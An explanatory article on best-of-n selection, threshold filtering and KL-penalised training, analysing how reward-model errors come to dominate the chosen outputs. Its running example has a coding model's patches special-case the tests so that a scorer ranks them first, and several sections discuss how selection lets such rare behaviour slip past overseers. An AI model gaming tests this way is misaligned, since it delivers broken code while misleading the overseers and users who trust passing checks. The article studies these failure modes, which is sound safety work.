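# Best-of-n selection and reward-model filtering as a source of atypical chosen actions

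## What best-of-n selection is and when a chosen output counts as atypical

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually produce different outputs. The *base distribution* is the distribution of outputs a model gives for a prompt when it is sampled once. A *typical sample* is one output from that distribution, with no selection applied. "Typical" describes how the output was produced, so a very odd output can still be a typical sample, though it will rarely occur.

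Many systems choose their output by *best-of-n* selection, in which the system draws n candidates independently from the base distribution, scores each one, uses the candidate with the highest score and discards the rest. The method, also called rejection sampling or reranking, needs no further training. Although every candidate is an ordinary draw, the chosen one comes from the top of the score distribution, and someone who has read only typical samples may have seen very few outputs that score so high. Best-of-n matters for AI safety because that person may no longer be able to predict, check or approve what the system does.

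### The scorer

The scores usually come from a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict human judgements. In programming, automatic tests can provide the scores instead. Here, "reward model" and "scorer" both mean any model or test that gives each candidate a number meant to track its quality. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected around 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, asked people which answer in each pair they preferred, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of those judgements. The difference between two answers' scores represented the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other.

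That number is a *proxy score*. *True utility* is how good an output is by the standard the overseers care about, and for most tasks it is impractical to measure on every candidate. In a post on Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target), OpenAI gives the example of judging a claim's factual accuracy. A person has to check the claim carefully, so developers instead optimise a prediction of that person's verdict, which can be wrong. *Overoptimisation* occurs when more selection raises the proxy score but lowers true utility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to overestimate what the item is worth.

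*Threshold filtering*, a close relative of best-of-n, draws candidates and keeps only those whose proxy score passes a fixed bar. Tests suit this method because code either passes or fails. If every candidate fails, the filter returns nothing, and a developer who insists on an output has to keep sampling until one passes, whereas best-of-n would return the candidate that looks least bad. A *quantiliser* selects less strongly than either method at the very top of the ranking, because it picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score, and doesn't favour the highest scorer within that fraction.

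### Where developers use selection

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and answer questions with references, is the classic case of best-of-n selection. For their largest model, Nakano and colleagues ran 64 browsing sessions per question, each ending in an answer, and used the answer that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the selected answers to the same model's unselected ones 68% of the time. Training the language model itself by reinforcement learning against the same reward model produced answers that people preferred to that baseline 58% of the time. One explanation that Nakano and colleagues offer is that the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts than in one, and the reward model then scores what it found with the benefit of hindsight.

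Much of the current research use of best-of-n selection is in coding agents, language models that run commands in a software repository and read the results until they have a patch (a proposed change to the code). *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes sampling several candidate patches as a highly effective strategy for such agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) distinguishes this "parallel scaling", in which a verifier picks the patch to submit, from letting a single attempt run for longer. A system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab generates ten candidate edits per issue, each with a test that the model also wrote. It keeps the three edits that pass the most tests, and a further stage chooses among them.

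The chosen output depends heavily on the scorer. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent makes 16 independent attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and the highest-scoring patch is selected. When the agent ran on Qwen3-32B, a scorer that graded patches against a rubric chose patches that solved 40.6% of the problems, compared with 33.6% for a scorer that relied on agent-written tests.

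Selection also works on actions outside programming. The agent in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) rehearses up to 16 complete courses of action in a simulator, which predicts and scores their outcomes. Only the highest-scoring one counts in the real environment. On the AppWorld benchmark, using GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 52.3% with one rehearsal to 65.3% with 16.

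Companies use the same methods but describe them publicly in less detail. According to the trade magazine R&D World, Anthropic applied a threshold and then best-of-n selection to reach 82% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible regression tests (tests that existing features still work), and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Customers' requests do not necessarily go through the same process.

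Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can request best-of-n selection themselves. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Command line options* lists a "best-of-N" setting of one to four attempts per cloud task, with a default of one. A human may well do the scoring, because the June 2025 launch notice, reproduced in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invites users to review the solutions and pick the best approach.

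A system can sample in parallel without using best-of-n selection. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes a mode that generates many ideas at once but may also revise and combine them, so the final answer need not match any single candidate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation when it answers, but the card's introduction does not explain how the parallel runs are turned into one answer.

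Developers also use selection to build training data. They sample many outputs, keep the ones with high scores and train a model on them. Users don't see those outputs directly, but the outputs shape the trained model's base distribution.

### A running example

Suppose a coding model receives a bug report and writes a patch. In its base distribution, 30% of patches are correct and 69.9% are ordinary failures: the bug is still there, or something else has broken. The remaining 0.1% special-case the tests. Code of this kind recognises the particular inputs that the tests use and returns the results they expect, while the bug stays where it was. The scorer ranks correct patches above ordinary failures, as it should. It ranks the special-casing patches above everything. (The figures are invented.)

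This scorer is good by most measures. It almost never ranks the worse of two randomly chosen typical samples higher. Its one mistake is to put special-casing patches at the very top of the ranking. Best-of-n selects the top-ranked sample, so a special-casing patch wins more often as n grows.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) builds its analysis on the general version of this example. When a problem has a checkable answer, best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one, whatever the two groups' averages. In the example, incorrect patches rank far below correct ones on average because nearly all of them are plain failures, but an incorrect patch still ranks first whenever the batch contains a special-casing one.

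### Three senses of "atypical"

An output can be atypical in at least three senses, and the special-casing patch is atypical in only two of them.

An output can be improbable as text under the base distribution. Any particular long patch has a minuscule probability, since the probabilities of all its tokens multiply, so the sensible comparison is with other patches for the same prompt. By that comparison the winner is usually unremarkable. It came out of the model in the same way as its rivals, and the scorer does not normally take into account how probable the model found the text. The special-casing patch consists of a comparison and a return statement in perfectly familiar syntax. It may even be *more* probable, as an individual text, than any particular correct patch. The frequency of a group of outputs is the sum of its members' probabilities, and special-casing patches can be rare because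 there are few ways to write them, without each one being far-fetched. A monitor that flagged improbable text would have little reason to stop at this patch. (The link between score and probability is not always nil. A scorer that favours long answers will also tend to favour texts with a low total probability.)

An output can also be high in *score quantile*, which is the share of typical samples for the same prompt that score lower than it does. Khalaf and colleagues use this scale in their theory, ranking all possible outputs by proxy score and replacing each score with a position between 0 and 1. Typical samples are spread evenly over this range, whatever units the scorer uses, while winners cluster near 1. Because selection is meant to pick high-scoring outputs, this would happen even with a perfect scorer, so a high quantile alone does not indicate a problem. In the running example,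 when a batch contains at least one correct patch and no special-casing patch, the winner is a correct patch with a high quantile, which is the intended result.

An output can also be atypical because it belongs to a behaviour class that is rare in typical samples, and this sense should worry people. A *behaviour class* is a set of outputs that share a property an overseer cares about, such as editing the tests or, in the example, special-casing them. The definition requires that the overseer care about the property because every output, described finely enough, belongs to some rare class, such as patches of exactly 17 lines with a variable named `tmp2`. A rare output does not necessarily have a high quantile. A patch that deletes half the repository is rare, but any reasonable scorer puts it near the bottom, so selection makes it rarer still. Selection makes a rare class more common only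 if the scorer places it high.

The special-casing patch is therefore ordinary text from a rare class at the top of the ranking. The patch itself doesn't reveal this, because a single unselected draw can produce the same patch, character for character, and it would then be a typical sample. Selection changes how often such patches appear. Observing that change requires running the whole procedure many times on the same prompt and comparing the winners with typical samples. The atypicality that matters for oversight is a property of the distribution of winners, and a single winner is weak evidence about it.

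Two standard quantities compare the output distributions before and after selection. The *density ratio* of an output is how many times more likely it is after selection than in the base distribution. *KL divergence* is the average log density ratio over selected outputs, and it is zero when selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

### What overseers might want to know

An *overseer* is a person or system that must predict, check or approve what the model will do. Overseers often have evidence mainly about the model without selection. For example, OpenAI generally treats the safety results of plain GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, and evaluates Pro separately when it judges that the parallel setting could materially affect the risks. Whether this evidence is enough depends on what the overseer wants to find out.

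People often want to know how frequently the chosen outputs will fall in a named behaviour class. For example, a company deciding whether to let its agent merge patches unattended would want to know this for special-casing. But someone has to think of the class before they can measure its frequency. A reviewer who reads a few dozen typical patches from the running example will most likely see no special-casing, and so may not think to ask how often it occurs.

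An overseer might instead want to predict what the next chosen action will be. Sampling is random, so nobody can predict this exactly even without selection, but a rough forecast is often possible, such as a small change to the date parser with no new files. Selection does not necessarily make such forecasts harder. If the scorer keeps giving the highest score to the same trick, the winners may resemble one another more than typical samples do. Someone who knows the scorer's weakness could then easily predict them, while someone who knows only the typical samples would keep predicting an honest fix.

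The least a reviewer can ask is to be able to judge the chosen action after seeing it. A programmer who reads a patch will probably notice if it compares its input with literal values from the test file. A tired reviewer could miss the same comparison hidden in a lookup table, and the scorer can't serve as a check because it has already ranked that patch first.

These kinds of knowledge can occur separately. An overseer may know that one in twenty chosen patches special-cases the tests but be unable to tell which one, or may recognize every such patch on sight without knowing the rate. Recognizing them on sight is enough when patches wait for review, but it helps much less when the agent's action takes effect before anyone looks.

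## How choosing the highest of n samples reweights the base distribution

The base distribution, the scorer's ranking and n together determine the exact distribution of the selected sample. Overseers rarely know all three, but some results depend only on n, so they hold for every scorer.

### Where the winner falls in the ranking

If no two outputs for a prompt have the same score and each output is very improbable, as long texts are, then the score quantiles of samples from the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of n samples has a quantile below u exactly when all n samples do. Each sample's quantile is below u with probability u, and the draws are independent, so the probability that all n are below u is u^n. Differentiating u^n gives the density of the highest-scoring sample's quantile, n·u^(n−1).

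Before selection, an output's quantile u has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the ratio of the output's density after selection to its density before. With n = 64, an output at the top of the ranking is 64 times as likely after selection as before. The ratio drops to 1 at about the 94th percentile. An output with the median score becomes more than 10^17 times rarer, so in practice best-of-64 never picks it.

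At n = 64, 47% of selected outputs (1 − 0.99^64) score above the base distribution's 99th percentile, compared with 1% of samples drawn directly from that distribution. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Whether or Where?* how small a part of the ranking this is. A reviewer who reads 100 samples from the base distribution can expect to see about one from the region that supplies almost half of the outputs the system will use.

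The winner's mean quantile is n/(n+1), the integral of u·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1. This is also its *win rate*, the probability that it outscores one more sample from the base distribution. All n+1 samples are equally likely to have the highest score, and n of them were in the original batch, so the probability is n/(n+1). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this value is an upper limit on the win rate when scores can tie, with a tie counting as half a win.

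With n = 64, the selected answer scores higher than a separate, unselected one at most 98.5% of the time. In the WebGPT comparison, people preferred the best-of-64 answers to unselected ones only 68% of the time. Scorer errors don't explain the whole gap, because people also disagree with one another about which answer is better.

A score's quantile measures how rare the score is but not how large it is. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected top score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for n = 10, 2.5 for n = 100 and 3.2 for n = 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. Returns diminish this quickly because very high scores are rare under a normal distribution. The pattern would be different for a scorer that occasionally gives enormous scores.

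### How common a rare behaviour can become

Let p be the probability that a single sample belongs to some behaviour class. The winner can belong to the class only if at least one of the n candidates does. All n candidates fall outside the class with probability (1−p)^n, so the winner belongs to it with probability at most 1−(1−p)^n. This is at most np by the union bound.

The scorer plays no part in this proof, and neither does the rule that the highest score wins. The limit holds for any way of picking one output from n independent draws, so a Codex user who reads four attempts and chooses one can at most quadruple the frequency of any class. The simpler limit, np, survives even if the draws are correlated, provided that each one taken alone still has probability p of falling in the class. Neither limit covers a system that revises or merges its candidates. (What the np limit guarantees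 to an overseer is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

The probability of choosing a member of the class reaches its upper limit, 1−(1−p)^n, when the scorer ranks every member above everything else. In the earlier coding example, p is 0.1% and the scorer ranks special-casing patches first, so one is chosen whenever the batch contains any. An ordinary failure is chosen only if all n patches are ordinary failures, which has probability 0.699^n. In the remaining cases, a correct patch is chosen.

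| n | Correct patch wins | Ordinary failure wins | Special-casing patch wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 16 | 98.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 90.5% | almost never | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | almost never | 63.2% |

For small n, the rate of special-casing is almost exactly np. As n grows, the rate falls below np because many batches contain more than one such patch and only one can be chosen. At n = 1,000, the upper bound np is 100% and no longer constrains the rate, while 1−(1−p)^n gives 63%.

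The share of correct winners peaks at about n = 16. Before that, an extra candidate mostly helps, since it may be the first correct patch in a batch of failures. After that, nearly every batch already contains a correct patch, and an extra candidate is more likely to replace a correct winner with a special-casing one. The winner's proxy score keeps rising even as the share of correct winners falls. If only correct patches have value, this is overoptimisation, caused by the proxy misjudging one patch in a thousand.

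A behaviour that the scorer overrates can be common in the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a hypothetical model with five possible outputs, one of which is worthless and makes up half of the base distribution. If the scorer ranks that output first, best-of-4 selects it 94% of the time. Selection makes results worse from n = 2 onward, without first improving them.

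Gui, Shao and colleagues derive a similar limit for average true utility. Suppose that, at every quantile below the top fraction δ of the ranking, two scorers' outputs have the same average true utility. The average true utility of the outputs they select from n samples can then differ by at most 1−(1−δ)^n times the full range of utility. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of the ranking therefore makes little difference at n = 10 but can make a very large one at n = 1,000, so a developer who tests only small batches could easily miss it.

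### KL divergence and what it averages away

Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a distribution by its KL divergence, the average log density ratio over winners. For an output at quantile u, the log of the ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u over winners is −1/n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is therefore

log n − (n−1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The formula gives 3.17 nats for n = 64 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. The value grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n, and OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000 samples per prompt. In OpenAI's early experiments on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true utility began to fall.

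Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which several influential papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. They showed how loose it can be with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer prefers. As n grows, best-of-n returns the preferred output almost every time, so the KL divergence approaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

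*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) describes an idealised case in which the formula is exact. There are infinitely many possible outputs, each has its own score, and the scores vary continuously. Real models come close when every output is so improbable that a batch is unlikely to contain the same text twice. The condition is that n²δ is much smaller than 1, where δ is now the probability of the most likely output. A long patch would usually satisfy this, but a short factual answer may not. On the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even for n of about 20.

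Ties also make the formula overestimate the KL divergence. If the scorer in the running example gave the same score to all patches of the same kind, with three kinds in total, and broke ties at random, the KL divergence at n = 1,000 would be 4.15 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. Mroueh's proof covers such scorers, so the formula is still an upper bound.

KL divergence also limits how much selection can raise the average score. Mroueh shows that if high scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most σ·√(2·KL), whatever method produced the new distribution. For best-of-n, this limit is 1.7, 2.7 and 3.4 standard deviations at n = 10, 100 and 1,000. When scores are normally distributed, the actual gains are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2, so no other method could do much better at the same KL divergence.

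However, KL divergence is a poor guide for an overseer worried about rare behaviour, because the formula depends only on n, not on the scorer. At n = 64, it gives 3.17 nats both for a scorer that ranks special-casing first and for one that ranks it last, even though the first selects a special-casing patch 6.2% of the time and the second almost never does.

A rare class of outputs can also become much more common while adding little to the KL divergence. Suppose special-casing rises from 0.1% to 1% of outputs and everything else shrinks in proportion. The KL divergence is then 0.01·log(10) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999), which is only 0.014 nats. It is small because KL divergence averages the log probability ratio over all outputs, and the tenfold increase applies to only 1% of them.

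A distribution closer to the base can exploit the scorer's errors more than one farther away. In another of Wahi's examples, a model has three equally likely outputs and the scorer overrates the second. One altered distribution chooses the first output 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Another raises the overrated output from 33% to 40%, lowers the third by the same amount and leaves the first unchanged. The first distribution has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats from the base and the second only 0.013, but only the second exploits the scorer's mistake.

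The largest density ratio is more informative about rare classes than the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the largest ratio is at most n, so no class can become more than n times as common, which is the np limit again. At n = 64 its logarithm is 4.16 nats, only one nat above the KL divergence, but it limits every class separately rather than limiting an average over all of them.

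### Threshold filtering

Suppose a fraction q of samples from the base distribution pass the filter, and the system keeps drawing until one passes. Filtering removes the outputs that fail and scales up the rest equally so that the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio is therefore 1/q for outputs that pass and zero for those that fail. The system needs 1/q draws on average, and the KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q). A behaviour class with base probability p makes up at most p/q of the filtered outputs, and it reaches that share when all its members pass.

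The scorer's ranking of samples above the bar doesn't affect which one the filter returns. If the bar in the running example lies between ordinary failures and correct patches, 30.1% of samples pass, so the filter needs 3.3 draws on average. It returns a correct patch 99.7% of the time, while best-of-n reaches at most 98.1%, with 16 draws. Special-casing patches also pass the filter, but their top scores don't make them more likely to be chosen than other passing samples, so they make up only 0.3% of its output.

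Setting the threshold too high reverses the comparison between filtering and best-of-n. If the threshold is above the scores of all correct patches, only special-casing patches pass. The filter then returns a special-casing patch every time, after 1,000 draws on average, whereas best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with filtering, which they call "rewind-and-repeat". If a filter passes a fraction q of samples and scores don't tie, its output beats a typical sample with probability 1 − q/2. A filter that passes one sample in 64 uses as many draws on average as best-of-64 and has a higher win rate (99.2% against 98.5%), but also a higher KL divergence (4.16 nats against 3.17). A looser filter that passes 4.2% of samples has the same KL divergence as best-of-64, but its win rate is only 97.9%. Filtering therefore has a higher win rate than best-of-n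 for the same average computation, but a lower one for the same KL divergence.

### Training with a KL penalty

Developers can also obtain high-scoring outputs by changing the model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for high scores and usually subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. With this penalty, the optimal model gives each output a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(score/β). *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) includes a proof of this standard result.

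Best-of-n and KL-penalised training therefore both multiply base probabilities by a factor that increases with the score. For best-of-n, the factor is n·u^(n−1), which depends only on the output's rank, so doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale doesn't change which output is chosen. For KL-penalised training, the factor depends on the score's magnitude, so either change would alter the trained model if β stayed the same. Doubling β would cancel out the doubled scores, but no single value of β could undo stretching only the top of the scale.

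Suppose that the scorer in the running example gives ordinary failures 0, correct patches 1 and special-casing patches 1.01, and that β is 0.1. Under exponential weighting, special-casing patches make up 0.4% of outputs. If the scorer gives them 2 instead, their share rises to 98.7%. Best-of-n selects the same patches under both scorers, because both rank the patches in the same order.

A more extreme example comes from a comment on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), an AI Alignment Forum post. Buck had suggested that KL-penalised training doesn't generally exploit a scorer's mistakes more than best-of-n does. LawrenceC replied that this holds only if the scorer makes no huge upward errors. He imagined a million normal sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, plus one adversarial sentence that the scorer mistakenly gives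 100,000.

One of the million sentences is adversarial. A filter that keeps sentences scoring above 99 passes about 10,000 normal sentences along with the adversarial one, so it returns the adversarial sentence about once in 10,000 uses. Best-of-100 returns it about as often, since 100 draws make it at most 100 times as likely as a single draw does. These rates would be the same if the erroneous score were 101.

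Exponential weighting fails here. With β = 1,000, the penalty is so strong that the best normal sentence is only about 11% more likely than the worst. Yet the adversarial sentence still has a weight of exp(100), far more than the million others combined, so the ideal trained model would output almost nothing else. β would have to be about 21,700 to reduce that sentence to one output in 10,000. The best normal sentence would then be only 0.5% more likely than the worst, so training would have achieved almost nothing. LawrenceC mentions clipping extreme scores before training as a remedy.

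The example relies on a huge error. Elsewhere in the discussion, Buck argued that which method does worse at a given score depends on the joint distribution of scores and true utility. When the scorer's errors are small but still put a bad output first, the two methods perform much more similarly. In another version of Wahi's five-output model, the scorer gives 1.00 to a rare, poor output, 0.92 to a mediocre one and 0.80 to the best one. Average true utility starts at 0.31 and rises to 0.68 under best-of-n and 0.67 under exponential weighting, then falls as both methods overoptimise. At Wahi's strongest settings it is 0.10 for best-of-n and 0.40 for exponential weighting, but those settings aren't equally strong. Best-of-48 has about the same KL divergence as the strongest exponential weighting, and its average true utility is 0.41.

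A model trained with a KL penalty may also fall well short of the exponentially weighted distribution that the training targets. Choi and colleagues trained a small language model on preference data with direct preference optimisation, and the measured gain in quality was about half of what exponential weighting would give at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n has no such gap, because taking the highest of n samples produces the distribution n·u^(n−1) by construction.

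For a given KL divergence, best-of-n's win rate against typical samples is within one percentage point of the optimum at every n, with the largest gap at n = 2. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that the optimal weighting is proportional to exp(c·u), where u is the output's score quantile and c sets the strength of the weighting. KL-penalised training instead weights outputs exponentially by raw score. Gui et al. also train a model to imitate the winners, which avoids drawing n samples each time.

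The theorem assumes that the ranking is correct. When a reward model does the ranking, best-of-n is nearly optimal at winning comparisons scored by that model, including those it scores wrongly. The theorem also uses KL divergence as a proxy for all unwanted changes in a model's outputs. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch doubt that it is a good one, because distributions with the same KL divergence may behave in radically different ways. In their experiments, response length varied widely between trained models, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect this.

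## How the scorer's errors come to dominate the highest scores

Whether selection helps or harms depends on where the scorer's mistakes fall in its ranking. In the simplest model, an output's proxy score S is the sum of its true utility V and an error X:

S = V + X.

A positive X means the scorer overrates the output. Suppose for now that the error averages zero and is independent of utility, so the scorer overrates good outputs as often as bad ones. Someone who checked this scorer on typical samples would find it unbiased, but its scores for selected outputs are too high on average.

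### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With 30 such options, the average gap would be about 2.

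The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. At three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original simulation mistakenly gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. The curse affects best-of-n most when the candidates are about equally good, because the scorer's errors then decide which one is chosen.

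As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. This removes the disappointment but often leaves the choice unchanged. If all the estimates are equally reliable, they all shrink in the same proportion, so the same option still comes first and the decision maker expects less of it. The order can change only if some estimates are noisier than others.

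### Half of the winner's excess score

Suppose that the score is the sum of true utility and an independent error, both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that n = 100. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average about 3.55 above the mean. Utility and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts on average for half of this excess, or about 1.77. Selection with a perfect scorer would have given an average utility 2.51 above the mean, so the errors reduce the gain from selection by about 30%.

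The average error among typical samples is zero, and fewer than 4% of them have an error as large as the winner's average error. In this normal model, the score overstates the winner's utility, but there is no overoptimisation, because more selection keeps raising that utility. The winner's average utility is 1.09 at n = 10 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. Error makes up half of the excess score in both cases, because its share of the excess always equals its share of the score variance.

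### The calibration curve

Other kinds of error do cause overoptimisation, and a single curve shows when. Let Q(u) be the average true utility of outputs at score quantile u. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues use this calibration curve to work out what best-of-n achieves. The winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), so the winner's average true utility is

∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

This is a weighted average of the curve, and the weight moves towards the right-hand end as n grows.

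In the running example, a correct patch counts as 1 and any other patch as 0. Ordinary failures occupy the ranking up to quantile 0.699, correct patches from there to 0.999, and special-casing patches the rest. Q is therefore 1 between 0.699 and 0.999 and 0 elsewhere. The integral is 0.999^n − 0.699^n, which matches the shares of correct winners in the earlier table.

The curve also gives the value of one more candidate. A new candidate changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. The probability that it moves the winner from below quantile u to above it is u^n·(1−u), because the first n candidates must all fall below u and the new one above it. Each rise or fall in Q contributes its height times this probability to that value. In the example, going from n candidates to n+1 gains 0.301·0.699^n from the step up and loses 0.001·0.999^n from the step down. The gain is larger up to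 n = 15, so the peak is at 16.

If Q never falls, extra candidates never reduce average utility. If Q rises to one peak and then falls, average utility also rises to one peak and then falls as n grows, so a developer can stop increasing n once average utility stops improving. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that the graph of average utility against n has no more turning points than Q.

Average utility can turn more than once as n grows, although an earlier theorem by Khalaf and colleagues states that it turns at most once for any bounded true utility. The theorem allows only four patterns: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. These are safe to assume only when Q itself turns at most once along the ranking. Suppose instead that Q is 0 for the bottom half of the ranking, 1 up to quantile 0.99, 0 up to 0.9999 and 1 above that. The share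 of good winners rises to 93% at n = 6, falls to about 5% at n = 460 and climbs back to 99% by n = 50,000. Averaging over different prompts can also produce several turns, for example when easy prompts peak at a small n and hard ones at a large n.

### Thin and heavy error tails

Whether Q starts to fall near the highest scores depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of typical outputs are correct. A correct output scores 1 plus an error, and an incorrect one scores 0 plus an error drawn from the same distribution. An output with score s is then either correct with an error of s − 1 or incorrect with an error of s. The odds that it is correct equal the error distribution's probability density at s − 1 divided by its density at s.

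For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, these odds are exp(s − ½), which grows without limit as the score s rises. The Laplace distribution has density proportional to exp(−|x|), so its tails shrink at a constant rate, and the odds stay at e, or about 2.7 to 1, for any score above 1. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is *heavy-tailed*, meaning its tails shrink more slowly than any exponential. An error of 50 is almost as likely as an error of 49, so at high scores the odds fall back towards 1 to 1.

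| Score | Correct, normal errors | Correct, Laplace errors | Correct, Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded utility with independent errors. With normal errors, Q rises to the highest possible utility as n grows. With Laplace errors, Q levels off between the base distribution's average and that maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the base average, because an extreme score carries almost no information about quality. In that case, if any amount of selection raises Q above that average, some finite n is best.

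Average utility can peak at a small n. In the two-outcome example, Gui and colleagues calculate that it peaks at n = 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, at n = 11 for three and at n = 22 to 24 for five. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. Tripling the scale of the errors barely changed where the peak fell.

A scorer that is accurate overall can still have this problem. Gui and colleagues simulated batches of up to 512 candidates, with correlations between score and utility ranging from 0.5 to 0.95. When the errors followed a t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, average utility eventually fell at every correlation, though it fell later and less when the correlation was higher. With 30 degrees of freedom, average utility was still rising at 512 candidates, even though the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the base average. Mixing a small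 share of heavy-tailed errors into normally distributed ones eventually has the same effect, but it takes more candidates when the share is smaller.

Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which error distributions can make Q fall. Q never falls, whatever the distribution of utility, if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors both satisfy this condition. For any error distribution that violates it, Q falls somewhere for some two-valued utility.

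If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, the selected output keeps improving on average as n grows, but slowly. When outputs are either right or wrong and the errors have standard deviation σ, the share of wrong winners shrinks roughly like exp(−√(2·log n)/σ), which is slower than any negative power of n. With a perfect scorer, the winner would be wrong only if all n outputs were wrong, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in n.

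Independent errors cannot push the winner's average utility below the base average, no matter how heavy their tails are. An output with more utility and the same error gets a higher score, so better outputs win at least as often as worse ones.

### Unbounded utility and the KL penalty

The plateau and the return to the base average partly reflect the assumption that utility has an upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) drops this assumption and examines the average utility of outputs that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If the errors are independent and their tail is thinner than every exponential, average utility grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of utility is sufficiently thinner, average utility returns to its base value, which the paper calls *catastrophic Goodhart*.

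The difference comes from how large sums arise. When two normal quantities have a very large sum, both are usually fairly large, because an extreme value of either one would be much rarer. With heavy-tailed quantities, a very large sum usually comes from one enormous value and one ordinary value. If the error has the heavier tail, the enormous value is almost always the error.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed scores. Suppose that one output in t³ scores above t, for every t above 1, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that makes those outputs one in a thousand, and reduces the probability of all others in proportion, raises the average score by about 1.5, or 1.7 standard deviations. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.013 nats. If scores were normally distributed, a divergence that small could raise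 the average by at most 0.16 standard deviations. Raising the threshold to a million, and making the outputs above it one in a million, produces the same rise with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. If utility has thin tails, such a small divergence leaves average utility almost unchanged, so nearly all of the extra score is error.

Best-of-n cannot take this shortcut, because making a one-in-a-billion class a million times as common takes at least a million candidates per prompt. The proof also doesn't show that training would find the shortcut. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that a trained model's KL divergence would grow along with its score.

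Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. On 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for the highest-scoring strings, but the best one they found was no use for raising the average score, because producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average by less than 0.03.

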